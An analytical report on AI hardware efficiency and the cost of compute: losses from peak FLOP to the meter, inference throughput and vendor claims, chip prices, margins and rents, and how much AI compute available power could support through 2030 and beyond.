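MFU usually covers only the time a run is working, so failures are a separate loss. Dally told the National Academies workshop that faults in large clusters can force disruptive restarts. If a cluster fails every ten hours and saves its progress every hour, the run loses half an hour of work per failure on average. That wastes 5% of the run, not counting restart time.

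### From peak to meter

The table shows the losses between an H100's FP16 peak and the electricity meter. It uses an MFU of 40%, Google's breakdown of the energy for a Gemini prompt (58% for active accelerators, 25% for hosts and 10% for idle machines) and Google's PUE.

| Loss | Share that remains | Efficiency after the loss (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|
| None (chip at its peak) | – | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Unused arithmetic, MFU of 40% | 0.40 | 5.7 × 10^11 |
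| Host processors and their memory | 0.70 | 4.0 × 10^11 |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.89 | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| Cooling and power conversion, PUE of 1.09 | 0.92 | 3.2 × 10^11 |

Removing all these losses would make the system 4.4 times as efficient, or 8.7 times if MFU is 20%, measured against the FP8 peak. Idle machines and site overhead together multiply energy use by 1.2, within the range of 1.1 to 1.5 that Mamaluy and colleagues use for such losses.

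The chain combines figures for training on GPUs with Google's data for answering prompts on its own chips. A training cluster probably keeps fewer machines in reserve, but it needs a larger network, which has no row in the table. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt Rubin site provides a check that includes the network. The plan allots 2.5 kW of site power to each 1.8 kW chip, so 72% of the power reaches the chips. Replacing the last three rows with that figure, while keeping the MFU at 40%, lowers the possible gain from 4.4-fold to 3.5-fold.

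### Why doubling utilisation does not halve the energy

A chip draws more power when it is busier, because more of its transistors and wires switch, but the table assumes that it always draws its maximum. In *InferenceMAX™*, a report on a benchmark by SemiAnalysis, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) expect systems to stay below their rated power when memory limits the speed of text generation.

A simple model divides a chip's power into a fixed part and a part that grows with the work:

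power = maximum power × (s + (1 − s) × u)

Here u is utilisation and s is the fixed share. In Xue and Huang's simulations, static power made up 30% to 72% of a busy chip's energy, which gives a rough range for s. If s is 30%, doubling utilisation from 40% to 80% raises power from 58% to 86% of the maximum, and the energy per operation falls by 26%. If s is 72%, it falls by 43%, and the saving would reach 50% only if the chip's power didn't change with utilisation.

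This correction lowers the possible gain across the whole chain to 2.5- to 3.6-fold at an MFU of 40%, and to 3.8- to 6.8-fold at 20%. Even if restarts and the network took another fifth of the energy, the highest figure would rise only to 8.5-fold. These gains also assume an MFU of 100%, which no run reaches. Raising MFU from 40% to 60% would save 17% to 29% of the energy.

### Text generation

A language model answers in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer one token at a time. Patel and Singh explain that the units mostly wait for memory in this second phase. Large services often run the two phases on separate groups of GPUs so that new prompts don't interrupt answers in progress.

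Fast replies use far less of the peak than the 10% that Fu gives as a common upper figure for inference. CoreWeave tested a pre-production Rubin rack with DeepSeek R1, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. At 300 tokens a second per user, Ibarra and colleagues derive an output of 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt. Each output token came with eight prompt tokens, so the system processed nine in all:

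96,446 × 9 × 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s ÷ 10^6 W ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP/J

That is about 0.3% of Rubin's FP4 peak. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out arithmetic on the key-value cache and uses rated power.

Much of this gap comes from choosing to serve each user quickly. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, a 30-fold loss. If Rubin behaved similarly, it would use about 10% of its peak when serving users slowly, close to Fu's figure.

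Software still has room to improve at high speeds. Producing one token with the model GLM-5 at 8 bits requires reading about 42 gigabytes of weights. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second, enough for roughly 1,500 tokens a second for one user. The best conventional software reached 136, about an eleventh of that. TileRT, which runs the model as one continuous program instead of starting thousands of small ones, reached 494. That is 3.6 times as fast as the conventional software, but still about a third of what the hardware's memory bandwidth allows.

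Faster replies don't necessarily save energy. With longer prompts, TileRT produced 160 tokens a second per B200 while serving one user at 340 tokens a second. Conventional software on a GB300 rack, which uses Blackwell Ultra chips, produced 240 tokens a second per GPU while serving each user at 154. The two systems produced nearly the same number of tokens per watt of rated chip power.

Multi-token prediction can save much more. The model guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that this method cut the cost of a million tokens from $2.35 to $0.11 on GB300 systems at 150 tokens a second per user. This 21-fold gain on unchanged chips shows that the limit of one order of magnitude doesn't hold for fast text generation. The gain is smaller at more ordinary speeds.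 Chen and colleagues found that the method raised output two- to threefold at some speeds between 70 and 140 tokens a second per user.

### What tokens per megawatt measures

Operators increasingly compare systems by tokens per second per megawatt. Chen and colleagues calculate this by dividing measured output by the rated power of the GPUs, hosts and network, plus conversion losses and cooling. The result measures output against the grid capacity an operator must reserve, rather than the energy actually used. NVIDIA says that running GPUs below their maximum power could fit up to 30% more of them into a 500-megawatt site. With 30% more GPUs, each would have 23% less power, so total output would rise by less than 30%.

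The result also depends on which tokens and GPUs are counted. CoreWeave counted only output tokens but included the power of the GPUs that process prompts. SemiAnalysis normally divides output tokens by the power of only the GPUs that generate them, so Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their own data before comparing the two.

Gains in tokens per megawatt also come from both better chips and better software. NVIDIA claims a millionfold improvement over six chip generations. Dally's 1,250-fold gain from hardware, multiplied by the more than 1,000-fold gain he credits to software, is about the same, though the periods may differ. New chips benefit most from software updates. Patel and colleagues found that the B200's output doubled at some speeds in about four months, while the older H200's did not change in one mature setup. In IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance,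 cost savings* (2026), NVIDIA claims up to a fivefold gain for GB200 racks on low-latency work over a similar period.

The table compares the companies' claims with SemiAnalysis' results. Speeds are in tokens a second per user.

| Comparison | Company's claim per megawatt | SemiAnalysis' result per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | – | 3×; 7× at a speed of 180 |
| MI300X to MI355X | – | 3.4× at 90 |
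| H200 to GB200 rack | 25× (over H100) | 8× at 30 |
| H100 to GB300 rack | up to 50× | about 50× at 116 |
| GB200 rack with 2025 software to Rubin | 10× at 150 | under 3× at low speeds, 10× at 150 |
| GB300 rack to Rubin | up to 30× at 160, coding agents | 2× up to 100, 4× near 200, single replies |

SemiAnalysis is more independent than the chip makers, but they lend it hardware and submit their own software settings. Its Rubin figures are based on CoreWeave's measurements, which Ibarra and colleagues had not verified.

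The 50-fold gain in output per watt is calculated from rated power. Patel and colleagues measured up to 100 times as much output per GPU from the GB300 as from the H100, and the GB300 has twice the rated power. That comparison used FP4 on the GB300 and FP8 on the H100. With FP8 on both chips, the ratio per GPU was 65. NVIDIA bases its own 50-fold claim on SemiAnalysis' data, so that claim isn't independent confirmation.

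Ratios tend to be large when the older system is near its top speed. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's lead over GB300 reached 5.4-fold at 300 tokens a second per user, because GB300 could barely run that fast, and at 350 it couldn't serve the model at all. The ratio also depends on the model. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 system with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many with the larger Kimi K3.

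At ordinary speeds, the gains match the chips' specifications much more closely. The threefold gain from the H100 to the B200 is close to the 3.2-fold rise in peak efficiency between FP8 on the older chip and FP4 on the newer one. Rubin's twofold lead over GB300 fits a 1.8-fold rise in peak FP4 efficiency. It also fits a 2.2-fold rise in memory bandwidth per watt, since Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth for about 1.3 times the power.

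Estimates differ most for coding agents, which work through long sessions of many steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) announced a SemiAnalysis benchmark for this work. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) presented NVIDIA's claim for Rubin the same day, before SemiAnalysis had reviewed the result. According to *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), SemiAnalysis later found up to 67 times the output per dollar at 170 tokens a second per user, but estimated only 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 configuration. Revenue depends on token prices as well as output, so the 39% doesn't measure efficiency. For forecasting hardware, the twofold lead at ordinary speeds is a better guide than the 30-fold or 67-fold figure.

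## How far can the price of compute fall?

Most of the cost of owning an AI chip is the purchase price, so compute can get cheaper even if chips never do another operation per joule. The cost of an operation is

cost per operation = (hardware price + lifetime electricity + facility cost) ÷ lifetime operations

The hardware price includes a share of the server and network costs, and the facility cost covers the building and its power and cooling equipment. Lifetime operations equal the chip's speed times the number of seconds it works.

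Five years is 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, so with the $30,000 that Ho and colleagues give for an H100 and $3,000 for its electricity, peak speed works out at

10^15 FLOP/s × 1.58 × 10^8 s ÷ $33,000 ≈ 5 × 10^18 FP16 FLOP per dollar

At a utilisation of 40%, this falls to about 2 × 10^18. The example leaves out the server, the network and the building.

### The floor set by electricity

If hardware and buildings were free, the owner would still pay for power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. Multiplying by efficiency gives the most operations a dollar could buy:

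- at the H100's efficiency: 3.6 × 10^7 J × 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP
- at the ceiling for conventional chips: 3.6 × 10^7 J × 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J ≈ 10^22 FLOP.

The second figure is about 2,200 times what the H100 provides today. Better efficiency contributes a factor of 207, and removing every cost except electricity contributes a factor of about 11 ($33,000 ÷ $3,000). The total is 3.3 orders of magnitude, well short of the six that, according to Epoch AI, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected from 2020 onwards.

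A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would not by itself cut the cost of compute 207-fold. Suppose a new chip matched the H100's speed on 3.4 watts and still sold for $30,000. Its electricity would cost almost nothing, but the cost per operation would fall by only 9%. The full 207-fold reduction would require a chip 207 times as fast as the H100 at the same price and power. NVIDIA's low-voltage test chip suggests that this would be hard, because it needs far more silicon to reach the same speed.

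### What leading chips cost to make, buy and rent

Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Its figures for performance per dollar imply a price of about $42,000 for each GPU in a GB300. These prices cover the chip module but not the server.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates NVIDIA's gross margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000, or five times the production cost.

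The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives GPU rental prices from the trading platform Ornn. *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable) lists the on-demand rates of Nebius, which rents out GPUs.

| Chip | Production cost | Selling price | Hourly rent, Ornn, September 2026 | Hourly rent, Nebius, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
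| H100 | – | $26,000 | $3.28 | $4.50 |
| H200 | – | – | $4.56 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $6,400 | about $32,000 | $6.75 | $8.50 |
| B300 | – | about $42,000 (in a GB300) | – | $9.50 |

The two sets of rental prices differ because there is no single market price. S&P Global Energy, which publishes daily price assessments, notes that prices vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract.

An H100 and its electricity cost $33,000 over five years, or 75 cents an hour, which is less than a quarter of Ornn's rent. The rest of the rent has to cover the server, network, building, staff, interest, unrented hours and the provider's profit. Some of these costs are large. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that server components made up 15–22% of the cost of training key frontier models and the links between servers 9–13%, while energy made up only 2–6%.

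### The seller's margin

NVIDIA's margin is the largest part of a B200's price. If competition cut it from 80% to 50%, the chip's price would fall by a factor of 2.5, to $12,800.

SemiAnalysis put the margin on NVIDIA's H100 chip above 85% in 2024. The margin on complete systems is probably lower, according to Epoch AI. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* gives NVIDIA's reported company-wide margin as 75%. The margin couldn't fall to zero for long, because it has to cover research, development and software, which the production cost excludes.

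Some large buyers avoid this margin by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, at the price Google pays its suppliers, provides 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The GB300, at the price NVIDIA charges its customers, provides 2.3 times as much. A B200 priced at its production cost would provide about 9 times as much as the H100, so the TPU's lead comes more from avoiding NVIDIA's margin than from cheaper manufacturing.

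Competition is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who will presumably pay more than Google does.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Memory accounts for about $2,900 of the B200's production cost, since the chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM at roughly $15 per gigabyte. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor in one unit, adds $1,100. The processor accounts for less than 15% of the production cost.

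The inputs support that share, though it seems low for the part that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer, the disc of silicon on which TSMC makes the chips, costs $17,000. A wafer has room for about 64 dies the size of each of the B200's two processor dies. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440, so the pair costs just under $900.

Doubling the wafer price would therefore add only about $1,100 to the production cost, including the processors lost when packaging fails. If NVIDIA passed on just that cost, the selling price would rise by less than 4%. Doubling the memory price would add about $3,600 to the production cost, which would raise the selling price by 11% if passed on in the same way. Likewise, cheaper transistors can no longer reduce the production cost much unless memory gets cheaper too.

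Manufacturers can also learn to waste less. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work, and when a package fails, its processor and memory are lost too. If the current yield is in the middle of that range, perfect yields in manufacturing and packaging would cut the cost of a B200 by about a fifth. The $6,400 also includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, so competition among suppliers could lower it further.

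Higher production volume mostly helps newcomers. Live in the Future uses $500 million as the cost of designing a custom chip. Spread over 50,000 chips, that would be $10,000 each, but over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units in Epoch AI's cost model, it would be about $100 per chip.

### Longer lives, cheaper capital and cheaper power

Keeping an H100 for ten years instead of five would double its lifetime operations and add $3,000 of electricity. A dollar would then buy 1.8 times as much compute.

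Owners replace chips sooner than that because newer ones are better. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. After that, owners can still use the chip for other work. On cost alone, an H100 is worth running until a new chip's full cost per operation falls below the H100's electricity cost per operation. The new chip would have to be about 11 times as cost-effective as the H100, which takes about six years at the recent improvement rate of 49% a year.

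If hardware progress slowed, chips would stay in use for longer. Owners would then spread the purchase price over more years, so part of the decline in the price of compute could come after efficiency stopped improving.

People disagree about whether today's chips will last six years. According to 정, the short seller Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming too long a life for their chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports evidence against his claim from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rents for every GPU the firm tracked were 9% to 143% higher than a steady loss of value over six years would imply, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January 2026. But new chips were scarce in 2026, which raised the value of old ones, so these rents are weak evidence of how long chips last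 in normal times.

Cheaper borrowing would help less. Repaying $30,000 over five years costs about $39,600 at 10% interest and $34,600 at 5%, a saving of 12%. The same rate cut would save about a third on a building paid off over twenty years.

Cheaper power matters little at first, since halving its price would lower the cost of an H100's operations by only about 5%. But at the floor, where power is the only cost, it would double the operations a dollar buys. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of powering chips is approaching the cost of making them, before the seller's markup. Running a B200 at full power for five years uses $4,400 of electricity, while the chip costs $6,400 to produce.

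### Why the second factor can't be fully collected

The table shows how these savings combine for a B200. The costs include only the chip and its electricity, and the cost of a ten-year life is halved so that every row covers the same amount of computing.

| Assumption | Chip | Electricity | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present price, five years | $32,000 | $4,400 | $36,400 | 1× |
| Gross margin of 50% | $12,800 | $4,400 | $17,200 | 2.1× |
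| Sold at production cost | $6,400 | $4,400 | $10,800 | 3.4× |
| Production cost, ten-year life | $3,200 | $4,400 | $7,600 | 4.8× |
| The same, with power at 5 cents | $3,200 | $2,200 | $5,400 | 6.7× |
| Free chip, power at 10 cents | $0 | $4,400 | $4,400 | 8.3× |

The factor is 8.3 for the B200, compared with 11 for the H100, because the B200 uses more power per dollar of purchase price. The price of compute could fall by the full factor of 8.3 only if chips were free, but every chip requires silicon, memory and factory time. Even a B200 sold at cost and run for ten years would cost 1.7 times as much as its electricity alone.

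Approaching the floor gets harder as efficiency improves. A chip at the ceiling would do 207 times as much work as the H100 for the same $3,000 of electricity. If the chip itself also cost $3,000, it would be about 2,000 times cheaper than the H100 per unit of speed, but the total cost would still be twice the floor. Getting within 10% of the floor would require hardware about 20,000 times cheaper than the H100 per unit of speed.

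The factor also depends on which parts of the system the estimate includes. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Five years of electricity at that power would cost $1.3 billion, so removing the hardware cost would make its computing about six times cheaper. This ratio is smaller than the H100's because the electricity bill covers the whole site. Including the cost of the building would raise the ratio, and Epoch AI describes the added cost of servers, clusters and facilities as substantial.

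A three- to fivefold gain from costs other than electricity therefore seems plausible without better technology, mostly from a smaller seller's margin. Together with the full 207-fold gain in efficiency, that would make compute roughly 600 to 1,000 times cheaper, well short of 2,200. Even this estimate assumes that a much faster chip would cost no more to make than a current one.

### The price-performance trend

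Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format, so an FP4 operation counts for a quarter of an FP16 one. This keeps most of the gain from lower-precision formats out of the trend.

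Most of the growth came from one change of chip generation, from the H100 to Blackwell. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Three years that include one such jump are a weak basis for a forecast, but a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's P100 from 2016.

The GB300 provides 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, while the older GB200 provides 1.8 times as much. But the GB300's score depends on FP4. At FP8 it is no faster than the GB200 but costs more, so its performance per dollar would fall to about 1.6 times the H100's.

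*What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run rate, a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. It also says the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. That figure seems to be based on 8-bit arithmetic for the H100 and 16-bit for the P100. At 16 bits on both, the gain is about ninefold in six years, or 44% a year.

Performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at similar rates, so the watts used per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, according to Epoch AI. Electricity has therefore remained a small part of the five-year total cost, at about 13% for a GB300 compared with 9% for an H100 bought in 2023.

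### Why compute became dearer in 2026

New chips offered more performance per dollar, but over the same period they became more expensive to rent. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, the B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.19 a year later, an increase of 58%. Andreessen Horowitz, citing Ornn's data, reported that rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 between January and the autumn of 2026.

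In a shortage, the gains from better hardware go mostly to its owners, not to renters. On Ornn's prices, a B200 costs 2.1 times as much per hour as an H100 and is 2.3 times as fast at the same precision. A renter who switches to the B200 therefore gets only about 10% more arithmetic per dollar, though the B200 also has more memory and supports FP4.

Memory is one cause of the shortage. Epoch AI describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the most significant he had seen in 25 years. According to Epoch AI, HBM's share of chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Over those two years, annual spending on components grew from about $22 billion to $52 billion, and memory accounted for two-thirds of the increase. HBM's share rose partly because chips carry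 more memory, so the increase in share doesn't measure the rise in price.

Power is also scarce. S&P Global's research arm estimates that the GPU servers shipped by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity. But electricity is a small part of the price of compute. A B200 that rents for $6.75 an hour uses at most 10 cents' worth of electricity in that time. The chip would still be well worth running if power cost ten times as much, so operators who can't get a grid connection will pay far more than 10 cents an hour for electricity from other sources, which lowers the number of operations a dollar can buy at the floor.

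Trade restrictions have also split the market, creating a price difference unrelated to the cost of making the hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a B300 "rack" costs about $600,000 internationally and reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, nearly five times as much. The lower price fits a server with eight GPUs much better than a rack with 72.

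Scarcity can also ease quickly. The B300's rent fell 7% in a few weeks in November 2026, after new US export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. Memory makers can build more factories and utilities can build more power plants, so 2026 rents are poor evidence of where prices will settle.

### The price of a token or a task

Customers usually pay for tokens, and the hardware cost of a token depends on software as well as on the price of the chip:

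cost per million tokens = rent per hour ÷ millions of tokens per hour

A B200 that rents for $6.75 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $1.88 per million. If better software doubled its output, the cost would fall to $0.94 per million with no change in the hardware or its rent.

Hardware's ability to run models can also improve faster than its FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index of agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips, which price per FLOP does not measure.

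The price of a task falls even faster, because developers find ways to do it with smaller models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running benchmarks at different dates and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.49 a year, software, smaller models and changes in sellers' margins must have contributed the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7.

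Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so a customer who always wants the best result may see little of the price decline. The 2,200-fold gap between the H100 and the electricity floor would close in three to five years at 5- to 10-fold a year, but would take about nineteen years at the hardware trend of 49% a year.

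## How much AI compute could the available energy support?

However cheap chips become, they need electricity, so the power available for AI limits how much computing the world can do:

total compute = power for AI × peak FLOP/J × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of peak performance left after all losses between the electricity meter and the model's useful arithmetic. Without those losses, 100 gigawatts (GW) of H100s would do 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s at FP16. Chips at Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling would do 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP/s on the same power.

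### Three amounts of power

The first amount is the electricity AI data centres may use in 2030. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that use by all data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and that use by AI-focused ones will triple. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, gives growth of 40% for conventional ones. Together, these figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, which is an average of 58 GW. The agency's later World Energy Outlook, as described in TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, projects that AI data centres will use an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030, close to the increase of about 340 TWh implied here.

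A tenth of the world's electricity would be more than five times as much, an average of 326 GW. The calculation uses the 28,600 TWh the world used in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026).

The largest amount of power, about 2 million GW or 2 petawatts (PW), is based on Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the most that solar power on Earth could supply to AI. The table gives peak FP16 FLOP/s, before losses.

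| Power for AI | Average power | H100 | Rubin | Ceiling for conventional chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres in 2030 | 58 GW | 8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| A tenth of world electricity in 2025 | 326 GW | 4.6 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Solar maximum on Earth | 2,000,000 GW | 2.8 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^27 | 5.8 × 10^29 |

Useful compute would be about 30% of these figures if 72% of a site's power reaches the chips and training uses 40% of their peak. With Rubin chips, the AI-focused data centres of 2030 would then do about 1.2 × 10^30 useful FP16 operations a year. The last column is a bound, not a forecast for 2030, because at the recent pace of improvement chips would not reach the ceiling until the early 2040s.

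Energy has much more room to grow than chip efficiency. Power rises about 34,000-fold from the first row of the table to the last, while efficiency rises only 130-fold from Rubin to the ceiling.

### How Davidson and colleagues reach their maximum

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

1. AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, because data centres used 1–1.5% and AI accounted for 10–20% of that.
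2. AI's share could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%.
3. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold.

Together, the two increases amount to a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and colleagues give as roughly 5. This would raise AI's electricity use from its 2025 level to between 1 and 3 PW. They add another nine orders of magnitude for solar power captured in space.

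The starting share that Davidson and colleagues assumed is now out of date. The IEA puts data centres at 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025, though its consumption figure of 485 TWh works out at 1.7%. AI-focused sites account for 170 TWh, or about 0.6% of world demand, which is at least twice the assumed share. The true share may be higher, since AI also runs in conventional data centres. A hundredfold increase from 0.6% would give AI 60% of all electricity, so reaching 10–30% takes only a 17- to 50-fold increase. That leaves room for AI compute on Earth to grow 50,000- to 150,000-fold, or by 4.7 to 5.2 orders of magnitude.

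By 2030 the remaining room would be smaller again, because AI will already have used up part of the growth while the maximum stays the same. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast of 33,600 TWh for that year. AI's 510 TWh would be 1.5% of that, so its share could then rise only 7- to 20-fold.

### What the 3,000-fold figure implies

Multiplying the world's average electricity use by 3,000 gives 9.8 PW. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply, estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6 PW. Producing 9.8 PW would therefore take panels covering 1.6 times Earth's land area, or nearly half its total surface.

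If the 3,000-fold increase applied to all energy use, about 18 terawatts (TW), the total would be 54 petawatts (PW), or roughly 60% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Solar panels covering the whole planet could not supply that much, because commercial panels convert a little over 20% of the light that falls on them and even the best laboratory cells convert less than half. Even on the lower reading, the figure is a physical extreme that ignores the needs of farming, cities and wildlife.

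Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. When the power comes from solar panels on Earth, most of that heat isn't additional, because the ground or sea would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. The extra warming depends on how much darker the panels are than whatever they cover. If panels on that area absorbed 5% more of the sunlight than the surface did before, they would add about 4 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth, compared with a net effect of about 3 from human activity so far. Reflective surfaces elsewhere could offset some of this.

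Fusion plants, or power beamed down from space, would add all of their energy to the Earth as heat. An extra 9.8 PW is about 8% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Because a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, the planet would have to warm by about 2%, or 5 °C, to radiate the extra heat, before counting climate feedbacks. Computers that used a billion times that much power would have to operate in space.

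Materials could run short much sooner than sunlight. The essay designs a lightweight solar power system and compares its needs with known supplies. At around 100 TW, the system would need more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain. One petawatt would take 884 million tonnes of copper, and the world's identified resources are 1,500 million tonnes. These figures from the essay's table suggest that copper would run out at about 1.7 PW, less than a third of the way to covering the land with panels. The essay nevertheless expects copper to become a limit only after panels cover most of the land. Aluminium is far more abundant and could replace some of the copper.

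### Computing in orbit

The Sun emits about 2 billion times as much power as the Earth intercepts, so the extra nine orders of magnitude would require capturing a large part of its entire output. Companies' plans are much smaller:

- Google announced in November 2025 that it aimed to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027.
- The start-up Starcloud has proposed a 5 GW station with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometres on each side.
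- SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Elon Musk has described adding 100 GW of computing a year.

Musk's figure is based on launching a million tonnes a year at 100 kilowatts per tonne. In the mid-2020s, the world launched a few thousand tonnes a year. Unless launch capacity grows several-hundredfold within a few years, orbital computing will add little to the 2030 total.

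### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast how large a single training run could be by 2030, considering four possible limits. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit reached.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
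| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The delays in the last row arise because a model's layers have to run one after another, and each step takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

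Epoch AI estimated the power for such a run by starting from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including servers, network and cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, FP8 to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

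27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

This estimate still looks about right. On Rubin chips at FP8, a run of the same length would need 4 GW if it used 40% of their peak performance, or 8 GW if it used 20%. Hardware available in 2026 is therefore already about as efficient as Epoch AI expected hardware to be by 2030.

Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have about 30 GW for AI in 2030. It assumed that the largest company would hold a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives 8 GW. It expected power to run short before chips. Its middle forecast was enough chips to match 100 million H100s, and those chips would need about 43 GW even at four times the H100's efficiency.

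The main obstacle in this analysis was time rather than money. Epoch AI estimated that gas and solar plants took less than two years to build, but that new transmission lines took about ten years and the queue for a grid connection about five. Building and running gas plants to power the chips would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware, or 40% by 2030.

### How power supply has developed since

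According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose combined capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. The IEA also says the largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households. That is about 2 GW by the IEA's own conversion, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for one campus.

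Data centres use less electricity than their capacity allows. TRT Haber reports that the world has 120 GW of data centres and that the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, which is less than half of the existing capacity. Experts whom Epoch AI consulted in 2024 gave a similar estimate of 40–50% of capacity. Running chips closer to full power could therefore provide considerably more computing than the 58 GW average for 2030 suggests, without any new grid connections.

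Equipment has become harder to get. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, lists waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Epoch AI's estimate of two years for a new gas plant now looks too short for any developer who hasn't already ordered turbines.

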